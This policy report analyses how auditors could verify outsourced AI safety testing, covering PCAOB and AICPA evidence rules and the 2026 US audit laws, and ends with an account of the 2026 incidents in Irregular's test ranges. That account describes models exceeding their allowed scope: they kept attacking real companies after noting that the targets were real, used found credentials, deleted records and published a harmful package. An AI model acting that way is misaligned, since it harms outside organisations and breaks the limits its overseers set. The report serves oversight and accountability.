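PCAOB ranks four ways to test a control by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. Suppose an evaluator requires an engineer to read the range's connection log after each day of testing and report any unapproved address. An auditor could test this control in four ways:

- Inquiry: ask the engineer how the review works and what counts as an unapproved address.
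- Observation: watch the engineer review today's log.
- Inspection: read the signed reviews from a test in March, along with any reports the engineer filed.
- Reperformance: search the original March logs for unapproved addresses and compare the results with the engineer's.

If the engineer signed every review but overlooked a connection, only reperformance is likely to reveal the mistake. Inspection would show a complete set of signatures. Observation would show only how the engineer works today, and the PCAOB warns that people may perform a task differently when someone is watching.

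An auditor cannot conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective, because an honest answer can be wrong. Irregular's staff could have sincerely told an auditor that their tests were offline, not knowing that the tests were misconfigured. Interviewing five more engineers might only have produced the same mistaken answer. The PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

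The PCAOB allows a narrow exception when an auditor has already tested a control and needs to know whether it kept working until the end of the year. If the risk is low, inquiry alone might be enough for the remaining months. This exception is poorly suited to containment because a failure could be serious and engineers may change a range's settings between tests.

Auditors can also reuse old tests of automated controls. The PCAOB lets an auditor conclude that a program tested last year remains effective, without repeating the test, if the auditor can verify that nobody has changed the program and finds that the controls over changes still work. This approach suits stable software. An evaluator that rebuilds its range for each client would have to establish a new baseline for automated controls, such as firewall rules, every time.

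Showing that a control failed usually takes less evidence than showing that it worked. A single log entry can disprove the claim that a range was offline, but clean entries cannot rule out a connection that the log didn't capture. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite occasional deviations. This is sensible for invoice approvals, where one missed signature rarely matters. For containment, one deviation could be the escape that the control was meant to prevent, so the criteria should state how many deviations are acceptable.

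### What to check before relying on a contractor

An auditor who wants to use someone else's work has to assess that person's competence and objectivity. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to use the work of someone who is low in either, however strong that person is in the other. The riskier the control, the more of the testing the auditor should do personally.

The auditor needs to read the contract to judge the contractor's objectivity. The PCAOB asks whether a company can significantly affect an outside expert's judgments, for example through payment, ownership or contractual rights. OpenAI's stated policy of not tying payment to results removes one concern, but an auditor would still have to consider whether OpenAI's right to approve what testers publish about unreleased models affects what they write.

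An accountant will find it harder to judge an expert's competence when the work is virology or the detection of deceptive behaviour. According to CFO Dive, the PCAOB does not expect auditors to duplicate an expert's work, only to evaluate whether it provides enough evidence for the conclusion. Under its rules, they examine the expert's data, assumptions and methods. An auditor reviewing a test of how long a task a model can complete might ask which version of the model the evaluator tested, whether the evaluator assumed that every pass was genuine, and how the evaluator looked for shortcuts. These questions could have prompted a review of METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, which was inflated.

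The auditor may need to hire an expert to assess the answers. If that expert has ties to the company, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do more checks or engage someone else. The auditor must scrutinize an expert with little objectivity as closely as one the company hired. This could be a problem in AI because few firms do this work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all list Apollo Research as a tester, so an auditor of any of the three might struggle to find an expert on model deception who is as experienced as Apollo and has no ties to the client.

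The PCAOB's rules on specialists do not cover information technology, which it treats as part of auditing. The auditor therefore supervises a penetration tester as a member of the audit team, but treats a virologist as an outside specialist. An expert in model deception does not clearly belong to either group.

If the evaluator has a Type 2 report, the auditor must check its scope, period and exceptions. PCAOB notes that one report may serve many clients' auditors, so each auditor has to find the tests that matter to their own client. The evidence becomes weaker as the tested period gets shorter or older. If that period ended well before the date of interest, PCAOB tells the auditor to ask about changes since then, such as new staff, new contract terms or known errors. The auditor also has to judge how serious each exception is rather than just count them, because two unapproved firewall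 changes on an unused range matter less than one during a test of an unreleased model.

The PCAOB also requires the auditor to inquire about the reputation, competence and independence of the accountant who wrote the report. AS 2601 suggests visiting the accountant to discuss the procedures, or reading the audit programme and working papers. This could be especially useful in AI testing, since an accountant with long experience of payroll systems may be unfamiliar with cyber ranges.

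An auditor who uses information produced by a company, including a contractor's records, must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so, and must judge whether it is detailed enough. Suppose an evaluator supplies a list of 60 test runs, but the developer's records show 64. The four missing runs could be harmless trials or the ones in which something went wrong. A log that gives only the daily volume of traffic could be complete but not detailed enough, because it would not show where the traffic went.

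The auditor will often receive the contractor's records through the developer, which adds another chance for error. When a company has received electronic information from outside, the PCAOB requires the auditor to understand where it came from and how the company stored and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the information was modified or test the controls over it. A developer might remove confidential details from a log and accidentally delete the connection the auditor was looking for. Getting the log directly from the contractor avoids that risk, but the contractor's own record may still be incomplete.

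If the contractor refuses access and no other evidence is available, the auditor cannot rely on the contractor's description alone. In a financial audit, the PCAOB requires the auditor in this situation to issue either a qualified opinion, which states an exception, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion.

### Five sources, ranked

The standards' rules imply the order of evidence below, from weakest to strongest, although the standards do not put every source into a single list. The example throughout is a firewall meant to keep a model off the internet during a cyber test in March.

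| Source | Reliance it supports | AI testing example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative or questionnaire | Enough to plan the audit, but not to conclude that a control worked | The evaluator answers "yes" to a question about whether its ranges are isolated | The person answering may know the policy but not the current settings |
| Type 1 report | The design of a control on one date | An accountant finds on 1 February that the firewall's design would block outgoing traffic | An engineer may loosen the rule on 2 February |
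| Type 2 report of relevant scope | The operation of the listed controls over a period | An accountant samples firewall changes from January to June and finds an approval for each | The sample may miss the faulty change, or someone may have approved a faulty setting |
| Another auditor's tests, open to review | The operation of a specific control during a specific test | At the request of the developer's auditor, the evaluator's accountant checks every network change in the March test and shares the working papers | The accountant may have started from an incomplete list of changes |
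| The auditor's own tests | The most, if the auditor has the necessary skill and access | The auditor searches the firewall's original March log and tries to reach the internet from a live range | The auditor may overlook a route that a model would find, such as a server for downloading software |

The largest gap in this ranking is between a Type 1 and a Type 2 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls, and the PCAOB states that such a report is not intended to provide any evidence that the controls operated effectively. A developer that accepts a Type 1 report from its evaluator therefore has an accountant's opinion on how the evaluator's controls were designed, but no independent evidence about any actual test.

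A Type 2 report also contains another auditor's tests, but they appear lower in the table because the evaluator and its accountant set the scope before the developer's auditor was involved. With a specific request, the developer's auditor can choose the control and the dates and then examine the work. The developer's auditor remains responsible for the conclusion. In a financial audit, the PCAOB does not let an auditor cite the provider's report as part of the basis for its opinion.

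Which evidence is strongest can depend on the question. Even a rough network diagram would be more useful for assessing containment than a Type 2 report that leaves it out. A Type 2 report that covers the date of the test may be better evidence than the auditor's own attempt to get through the firewall months later.

An auditor can sometimes rely less on the contractor by testing the client's controls over the contractor's work. In PCAOB's example, a company recalculates part of the payroll its provider has processed, and the auditor can test those recalculations. A developer could likewise rerun some of its evaluator's tests and compare the scores.

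This works best when the client sees much of the work. The PCAOB observes that a company may be able to control transactions it initiates itself, but may find this impracticable if the provider initiates, executes and records them all. A developer that hosts the model during a test has its own record of every request, but one that gives the evaluator a copy to run elsewhere may have only what the evaluator sends back. The hosting developer's record is still incomplete, because requests to the model do not show every connection the model's tools made from the evaluator's machines.

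### Examination, direct examination or agreed-upon procedures

In an examination of management's assertion, the evaluator first measures its own controls against the criteria and states the result. The accountant then tests whether that statement is correct. This approach suits a firm with the staff and records to assess itself, but a small red-teaming company may never have done so.

A direct examination removes that first step. AICPA (2020) created this option so that an accountant could measure a subject against criteria and give an opinion without a written assertion from the company. According to EY (2020), the option is available for reports dated on or after 15 June 2022, and firms could adopt it earlier. The accounting firm CRI describes two of AICPA's examples. In one, the accountant judges a daycare centre's safety practices against criteria from an educational organisation. In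 the other, the accountant calculates a company's investment returns and presents them in a schedule.

Both examples have counterparts in AI testing. An accountant could judge the conditions of an evaluator's work against the AEF-1 standard, if its terms are precise enough to serve as criteria. An accountant could also measure the share of 500 fixed prompts that a model refuses, using a written rule for what counts as a refusal. The result would be a number accompanied by the accountant's opinion, as with the schedule of returns.

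MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants, explains that the accountant must be independent of whoever is responsible for the subject and of whoever commissioned the work. If a developer commissions a direct examination of its contractor, the accountant must therefore be independent of both. A direct examination also could not produce a SOC 2 report, because AICPA defines SOC 2 as an examination of management's assertion. According to an AICPA chart in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed Attestation Changes*, accountants cannot perform a direct examination where another attestation standard requires an assertion-based one.

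Neither type of examination solves the problem of missing criteria. An accountant can give an opinion on whether a range connected only to approved addresses, but has no accepted way to judge whether a red team searched hard enough for ways to make a model help with a biological weapon. A developer could write its own criteria, but if it required only 20 hours of testing, a clean opinion would show only that the red team had worked for 20 hours.

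*Agreed-upon procedures* suit this kind of red-teaming better. The accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The steps might be to rerun 50 of the red team's recorded attacks and count how many still succeed, check that the team tested the version the developer released, and count the transcripts that a second expert read. A finding that 41 of the 50 attacks still worked would be informative even without an agreed standard for how many is too many.

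This leaves the reader to decide what the findings mean and whether the procedures were the right ones. Journal of Accountancy (2018) reported an AICPA proposal that the party commissioning the work should confirm that the procedures suit its purpose, and that the accountant could help develop them. If the developer commissions the work, it could choose 50 attacks that it has already fixed. The procedures should therefore come from someone else, such as a regulator or an independent expert, or at least require a random selection from the full record.

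A developer could commission more than one type of report on the same test. An examination would cover containment, agreed-upon procedures would establish facts about the red-teaming, and an expert in the field would judge whether the search was adequate. The expert's judgment would not be an attestation, and the developer should not present it as one.

### AICPA's 2026 proposals

The AICPA is revising its attestation standards, which determine how the auditor works, separately from its rewrite of the Trust Services Criteria. The main draft appeared on 26 February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026). It would revise AT-C 105, AT-C 205 and AT-C 210 (the standard for limited-assurance reviews) and strengthen their provisions on evidence and risk assessment. Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Proposal Related to Reporting Sustainability Information*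 (2026) describes a second draft, which would amend the standards for direct examinations and agreed-upon procedures to match.

Neither draft was final as of 22 August 2026. The comment period had closed on 30 June, the day GAO (2026) submitted its response, and AICPA's standards board was considering the comments. In March, WICPA's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* (2026) gave 2027 as the expected year of adoption.

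AICPA proposes to apply the final standard to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, provided it issues the standard by 30 June 2027. The accounting firm RSM strongly agreed with this timetable in its *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE Common Concepts, Examination Engagements*, saying that firms need the time to update their methods and train staff. Unless AICPA permits early adoption, accountants who start work on AI testing before the new standard applies will use the present standards. The new subject-specific sections in AICPA's *Proposed SSAE Sustainability Information* (2026) cover sustainability reporting, so examinations of AI testing would still fall under the general rules.

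## What laws and voluntary commitments require of an audit

AICPA's standards apply only once someone has hired an accountant, and until 2026 no American law required frontier developers to get annual audits of their safety work. Illinois then passed such a law, California passed two laws about the auditors, and six companies promised the White House that outsiders would check their controls. When testing is outsourced, the important questions about each law or commitment are who may audit, what criteria they must use, what access they get, and whether they may rely on work by the developer's contractors.

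### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The National Law Review describes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems.
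2. An internal team determines whether those controls operate as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer, like the test of operating effectiveness in a Type 2 report, checks whether a control worked in practice. But a SOC 2 auditor also judges whether the control's design was good enough to meet published criteria. Under the accord, the auditor compares the control with what the company intended. A developer that meant to block only a short list of dangerous websites could pass with a test range open to the rest of the internet. The four layers also set no period for the assessment, so an auditor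 could examine a full year or a single afternoon.

The accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, according to the National Law Review, and does not require companies to publish the results. It also has no provision on contractors. The first layer's wording on models that hack into systems would naturally extend to a contractor's cyber range, and Infosecurity Magazine connects that wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed. But the layer covers "training and deployment", and a pre-release test by an outside firm is arguably neither.

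The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These could eventually supply the missing criteria, but the signatories would then be writing the rules for their own audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

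The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, like the commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Those commitments called for outside testing but did not specify who would audit the technology, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. The accord adds a check on the company's controls to the check on its models.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act's audit requirement covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each developer must hire a third party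 every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section.

The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but does not have to be an accountant. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results. However, the Act does not define a financial interest or expressly stop a firm from auditing its own earlier work. A contracted evaluator could argue that its testing fees are ordinary payment for services, bid for the audit, and end up reviewing its own tests.

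The criteria for an audit come largely from the developer. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles ten matters, such as setting danger thresholds, securing unreleased models and using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The Act does not specify how hard a test must be or how a test environment must work, so how demanding the audit is depends on what the developer commits to in its framework.

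Suppose a developer promises in its framework that all outside cyber tests will run without internet access, but a contractor's engineer leaves a firewall open during a test. The developer has broken its framework, and an auditor who discovers this must describe the deviation in the report if it is material. If the developer had promised only to consult outside experts, the open firewall might not break any commitment the auditor had to check.

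The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. If a developer published a claim that its tests were isolated, the auditor would therefore have a claim to verify. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but it leaves open whether a developer can reasonably repeat its contractor's description without checking it.

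The audit report must contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of implementation by the company, its employees and its contractors. An auditor could hardly do this without asking how the developer supervises its evaluators. But the Act has no rule on whether the auditor may accept an evaluator's own account, or a SOC 2 report on the evaluator, as evidence.

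The Act's requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" might indirectly impose a rule on using other people's work. The Act does not define "generally accepted auditing standards", which normally refers to the rules for financial audits rather than the attestation standards. An accountant would probably apply the profession's rules on using other people's work, but a technical nonprofit would have no obvious equivalent.

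The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could make it harder for the auditor to keep evidence for its conclusions. It is unclear whether "materials" would include a login to a live test network, which the auditor would need in order to test the firewall.

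Access to a contractor's records is less certain. The Act penalizes developers and gives the auditor no separate power over outside firms. Whether an auditor can get the original logs from a contractor's range will probably depend on the contractor's agreement with the developer. A developer preparing for 2028 would need to include a right of access in its testing agreements before the tests take place.

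The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Readers will see the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, unless the developer redacts them. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have the audit or doesn't follow the framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

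The audit could matter more for containment than the Act's separate duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model left a contractor's range and broke into a stranger's server, the incident would probably not be reportable unless someone was hurt. The state might then learn about it only through the annual audit.

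### California's rules for auditors

California's two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate or recognise auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The registration law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or perform a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law.

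To register, auditors provide their contact details, certifications and operating procedures. Registration does not test their skill, and the state publishes a disclaimer that it does not endorse them. The law does require the members of an audit team to have the necessary expertise between them. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but there may not yet be any for dangerous-capability tests.

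AB 1405 is stricter than Illinois about firms that both work for a developer and audit it. It bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any control or assessment that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. An evaluator that ran a developer's cyber tests therefore could not conduct a covered audit of those tests. It could still audit unrelated controls, unless the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

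The law gives auditors no right of access, but they must disclose in their reports anything within scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available to them. For example, if a contractor refused to release its network logs, the auditor should disclose that the logs were missing. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

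AB 1405 treats accountants as meeting its independence and reporting requirements if they follow AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards and their report addresses the required subject matter. Following those standards also means following AICPA's rules on using specialists and other practitioners' work. For other auditors, the law has no specific rule on relying on contractors.

The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. It must consider applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they will use, so different organisations could start with different tests.

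SB 813 expressly states that no developer has to hire a designated organisation. A developer might do so anyway because an audit under the law's standards would be relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by its model. The criteria refer to models "in operation", which leaves some doubt about how much weight the agency will give to experience with pre-release tests.

The closest provision to a reliance rule in SB 813 is one against duplicate work. Where practicable, the agency must let organisations reuse audits and other assurance reports prepared for similar requirements, if those reports also meet this law's requirements. That could help an organisation apply for designation, but it does not specify when an auditor can trust a contractor's description of its test range.

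### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the duties both laws share with Illinois's: a published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports to state regulators and disclosure statements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws use the same core template, and Illinois added the audit requirement.

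California's SB 53, like Illinois law, requires a large developer to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with a new model. Regulators can take action against a developer for a false disclosure, but nobody has to verify the disclosure in advance.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with laws that rely mainly on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but lets developers do both internally. Under the Act, the European Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and may request access to the model, including its source code.

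The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators measure the model's risks, so their work is closer to the testing that Illinois auditors would review than to the audit.

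| Text | Who may audit | Criteria | Access | Relying on contractors' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Not specified | No provision |
| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The Act's main section and the developer's own framework | All reasonably necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | No rule, though the report must cover controls over contractors |
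| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor that does not review its own work | State law and recognised industry standards, where available | No right of access, but the report must disclose gaps | No specific rule; accountants follow AICPA standards |
| California SB 813 | An organisation the state designates, if a developer chooses to hire one | To be developed by 2028 | Not specified | No specific rule; the agency may accept reports made for similar purposes |
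| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission-appointed experts, or independent evaluators under the Code; no annual audit like that of Illinois | Systemic risks of the model | The Commission can request access to the model and source code | No equivalent audit to which a rule would apply |

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of outside checks argue that a developer should not be the only judge of its own safety. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and the National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to act because the federal government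 was unable or unwilling to.

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the bill's annual audit was contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. In California, the final votes on SB 813 were 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

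Critics object that mandatory audits become box-ticking, and they have some grounds under the Illinois Act, because an auditor can confirm that a developer followed a weak framework and the developer can then publish a favourable report. The requirement to describe the audit's methods and publish a redacted report offers some protection, because outside experts could compare the framework with the work done. The accord offers less protection because companies need not publish anything.

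There is little evidence on cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the agency running the auditor registry expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and covered the state's expenses, not the price of an audit. The Illinois revenue threshold exempts small developers, and a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can probably afford an auditor. Its contractors may be much smaller, and the Act does not specify who pays for the time they spend answering the auditor's questions.

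A shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve with money. Illinois lets an auditor hire technical experts, but many such experts work for evaluators that already serve the large developers. California's ban on auditing one's own work would bar some of them from particular audits, while a looser rule would admit people with a reason to defend their earlier results. The EU Code allows for the same problem by making an exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator.

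Even a good annual audit may come too late to catch problems before they cause harm, which is what supporters want it to do. Illinois does not require the auditor to finish before a developer releases a model, or specify which months the audit must cover. A developer could test a model in March, release it in April and receive the auditor's findings the following winter. The Act requires developers to describe how they review test results before deployment, so the auditor can check whether that review took place, but only afterwards.

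Congress could change these arrangements. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Illinois would let developers comply with a designated federal law instead of its own, but only if that law required audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315, so a federal requirement for model evaluations alone would not qualify.

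## The 2026 failures in Irregular's test environments

No law required anyone to audit a contractor's test environment in 2026. In the first seven months of that year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems while taking hacking tests built by Irregular, a security firm that tests unreleased models for developers. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, which was false. An auditor would call this a false description of a control.

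### From the first run to the last disclosure

The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI described were capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems during a test |
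| April | The earliest of three further Anthropic incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident, in which its models escaped from its own test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
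| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms that one of its models was involved |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes a postmortem |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January incident |
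| 18 September | Google's confirmation becomes public |

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known until then that the test machines were connected to the internet. Irregular therefore learned of a fault in its environment from a client. Two days later, it told OpenAI about the fault. OpenAI reported that Irregular also told it about related incidents at other developers.

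According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular notified all the affected developers in late July. Google's confirmation, which Bloomberg reported, came about seven weeks later. In between, public statements identified only three of the four affected developers that Irregular knew about.

Developers' lists of outside testers would not have helped auditors much either. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, yet that model attacked a real company from inside Irregular's test environment. Anthropic may count tests that a partner builds for it as its own, but an auditor who started from the published list would not have known to ask about Irregular.

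### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in six runs, or about one affected run in 23,500. Claude attacked the same organisation in four of the runs and a different one in each of the other two. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion, so waiting for a victim to complain would not have exposed the fault.

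The search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to scan the records missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for an independent review that METR was preparing. Those runs contained the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs and moved the first known breach from April back to January. Anthropic attributes all four tests to the same partner, which it named as Irregular in its July account.

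Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The first, smaller search is more instructive for an auditor than the size of the second, which was the news in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had good reason to look carefully and knew what it was looking for, but its list of 141,006 relevant runs still had a gap. An auditor who accepted that list as complete would have missed the same runs.

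The larger search found no other case of similar or worse severity, but there may have been milder ones. The search also relied on a Claude model's judgment of what other Claude models had done.

METR's investigation should eventually provide a second account. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report concerns AI research and is separate from the work on the hacking incidents. No METR findings on the four incidents appear to be public, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic.

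### What the models did

According to Anthropic's July assessment, the most serious breach involved Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, the model wrote at some point in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

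Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library, where it stayed for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. But one system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run. In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

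OpenAI's case resembles the one with Opus 4.7. A fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and an OpenAI model exploited the real website and operated it with credentials it had found. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had identified no effect beyond the site's own data. There is much less detail about Meta's and Google's models.

Anthropic has changed its explanation of why the models behaved this way. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In *Anthropic Versus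 Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, an explanation it later walked back.

The open connection is the immediate cause under both explanations. But if models may continue after seeing evidence that a target is real, a developer cannot rely on them to stop when a firewall is missing.

Written instructions are not a dependable backup either. None of the four prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a single warning at the start would have been many steps back for most of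 that time.

### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding?

The companies describe the cause somewhat differently. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one passage of its July account, and in another to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. OpenAI describes only a misconfiguration in an environment that was meant to be isolated.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available". It also argues that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. The company's planned improvements include a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with the client and documenting it, "to prevent future misunderstandings".

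An auditor would treat these as two different failures. If there was a misconfiguration, the companies had agreed on a sealed range but someone set it up incorrectly, so a control existed but did not operate.

If the two companies misunderstood each other, there may have been no such agreement. Irregular could have built a range with internet access, as some of its tests require, while Anthropic wrote a prompt for a sealed one. Irregular could then have accurately told an auditor that the range matched its design. The fault would have been a mismatch between the two companies' documents, which neither company's auditor would ordinarily compare. A written specification for the test, if one existed, would show which of these happened.

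Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's postmortem concentrates on the fictional company whose name turned out to belong to a real domain. Its staff normally check for such overlaps, but they missed this domain, which was not widely known. Irregular used "human oversight" to refer to this missed check, but Johnson (2026) used the phrase in a headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, to explain the incidents as a whole.

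The shared name explains why some models chose the wrong target, but not how they could reach it or why Mythos 5 could publish software in a public library during a different exercise. Irregular's claim that there was only one issue is plausible if that issue was the open connection, but in that case it affected more than one scenario.

Irregular disabled the affected test. That would be enough if the problem was an unfortunate name, but not if it was a network setting that other tests shared. Irregular also reports that it has fixed the access problems and added safeguards, and that it has no active issues. An auditor would have to test these claims, because they are another case of a contractor describing its own controls.

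### No total from Irregular

Irregular has not published how many incidents occurred or how many clients were affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company on 7 August whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and declined to give further details. The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether that referred to faulty settings or to incidents that clients had yet to disclose.

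The postmortem gives only a rate for the incidents, which occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations", usually after hundreds of steps. Readers can't calculate the number of incidents without knowing how many simulations Irregular ran. If it ran 50,000, there were at most four incidents, but if it ran a million, there could have been as many as 99.

The developers' disclosures can't be added up to get a total because they don't count the same things. Anthropic counts incidents, runs and organisations, Google counts systems, and OpenAI describes one website. A sum could also count one victim more than once, because Irregular reports that several clients' models attacked the same domain.

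Irregular has a reasonable motive for some of its silence, because its clients' unreleased models and test results are confidential. It says it waited to publish the postmortem until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but later in the document it refers to "some of the relevant parties". The second wording fits the dates better, since Google's confirmation came a month after the postmortem. Still, publishing a total without names would have revealed little about any one client, and other clients could have learned from it whether the mistake was isolated or recurring.

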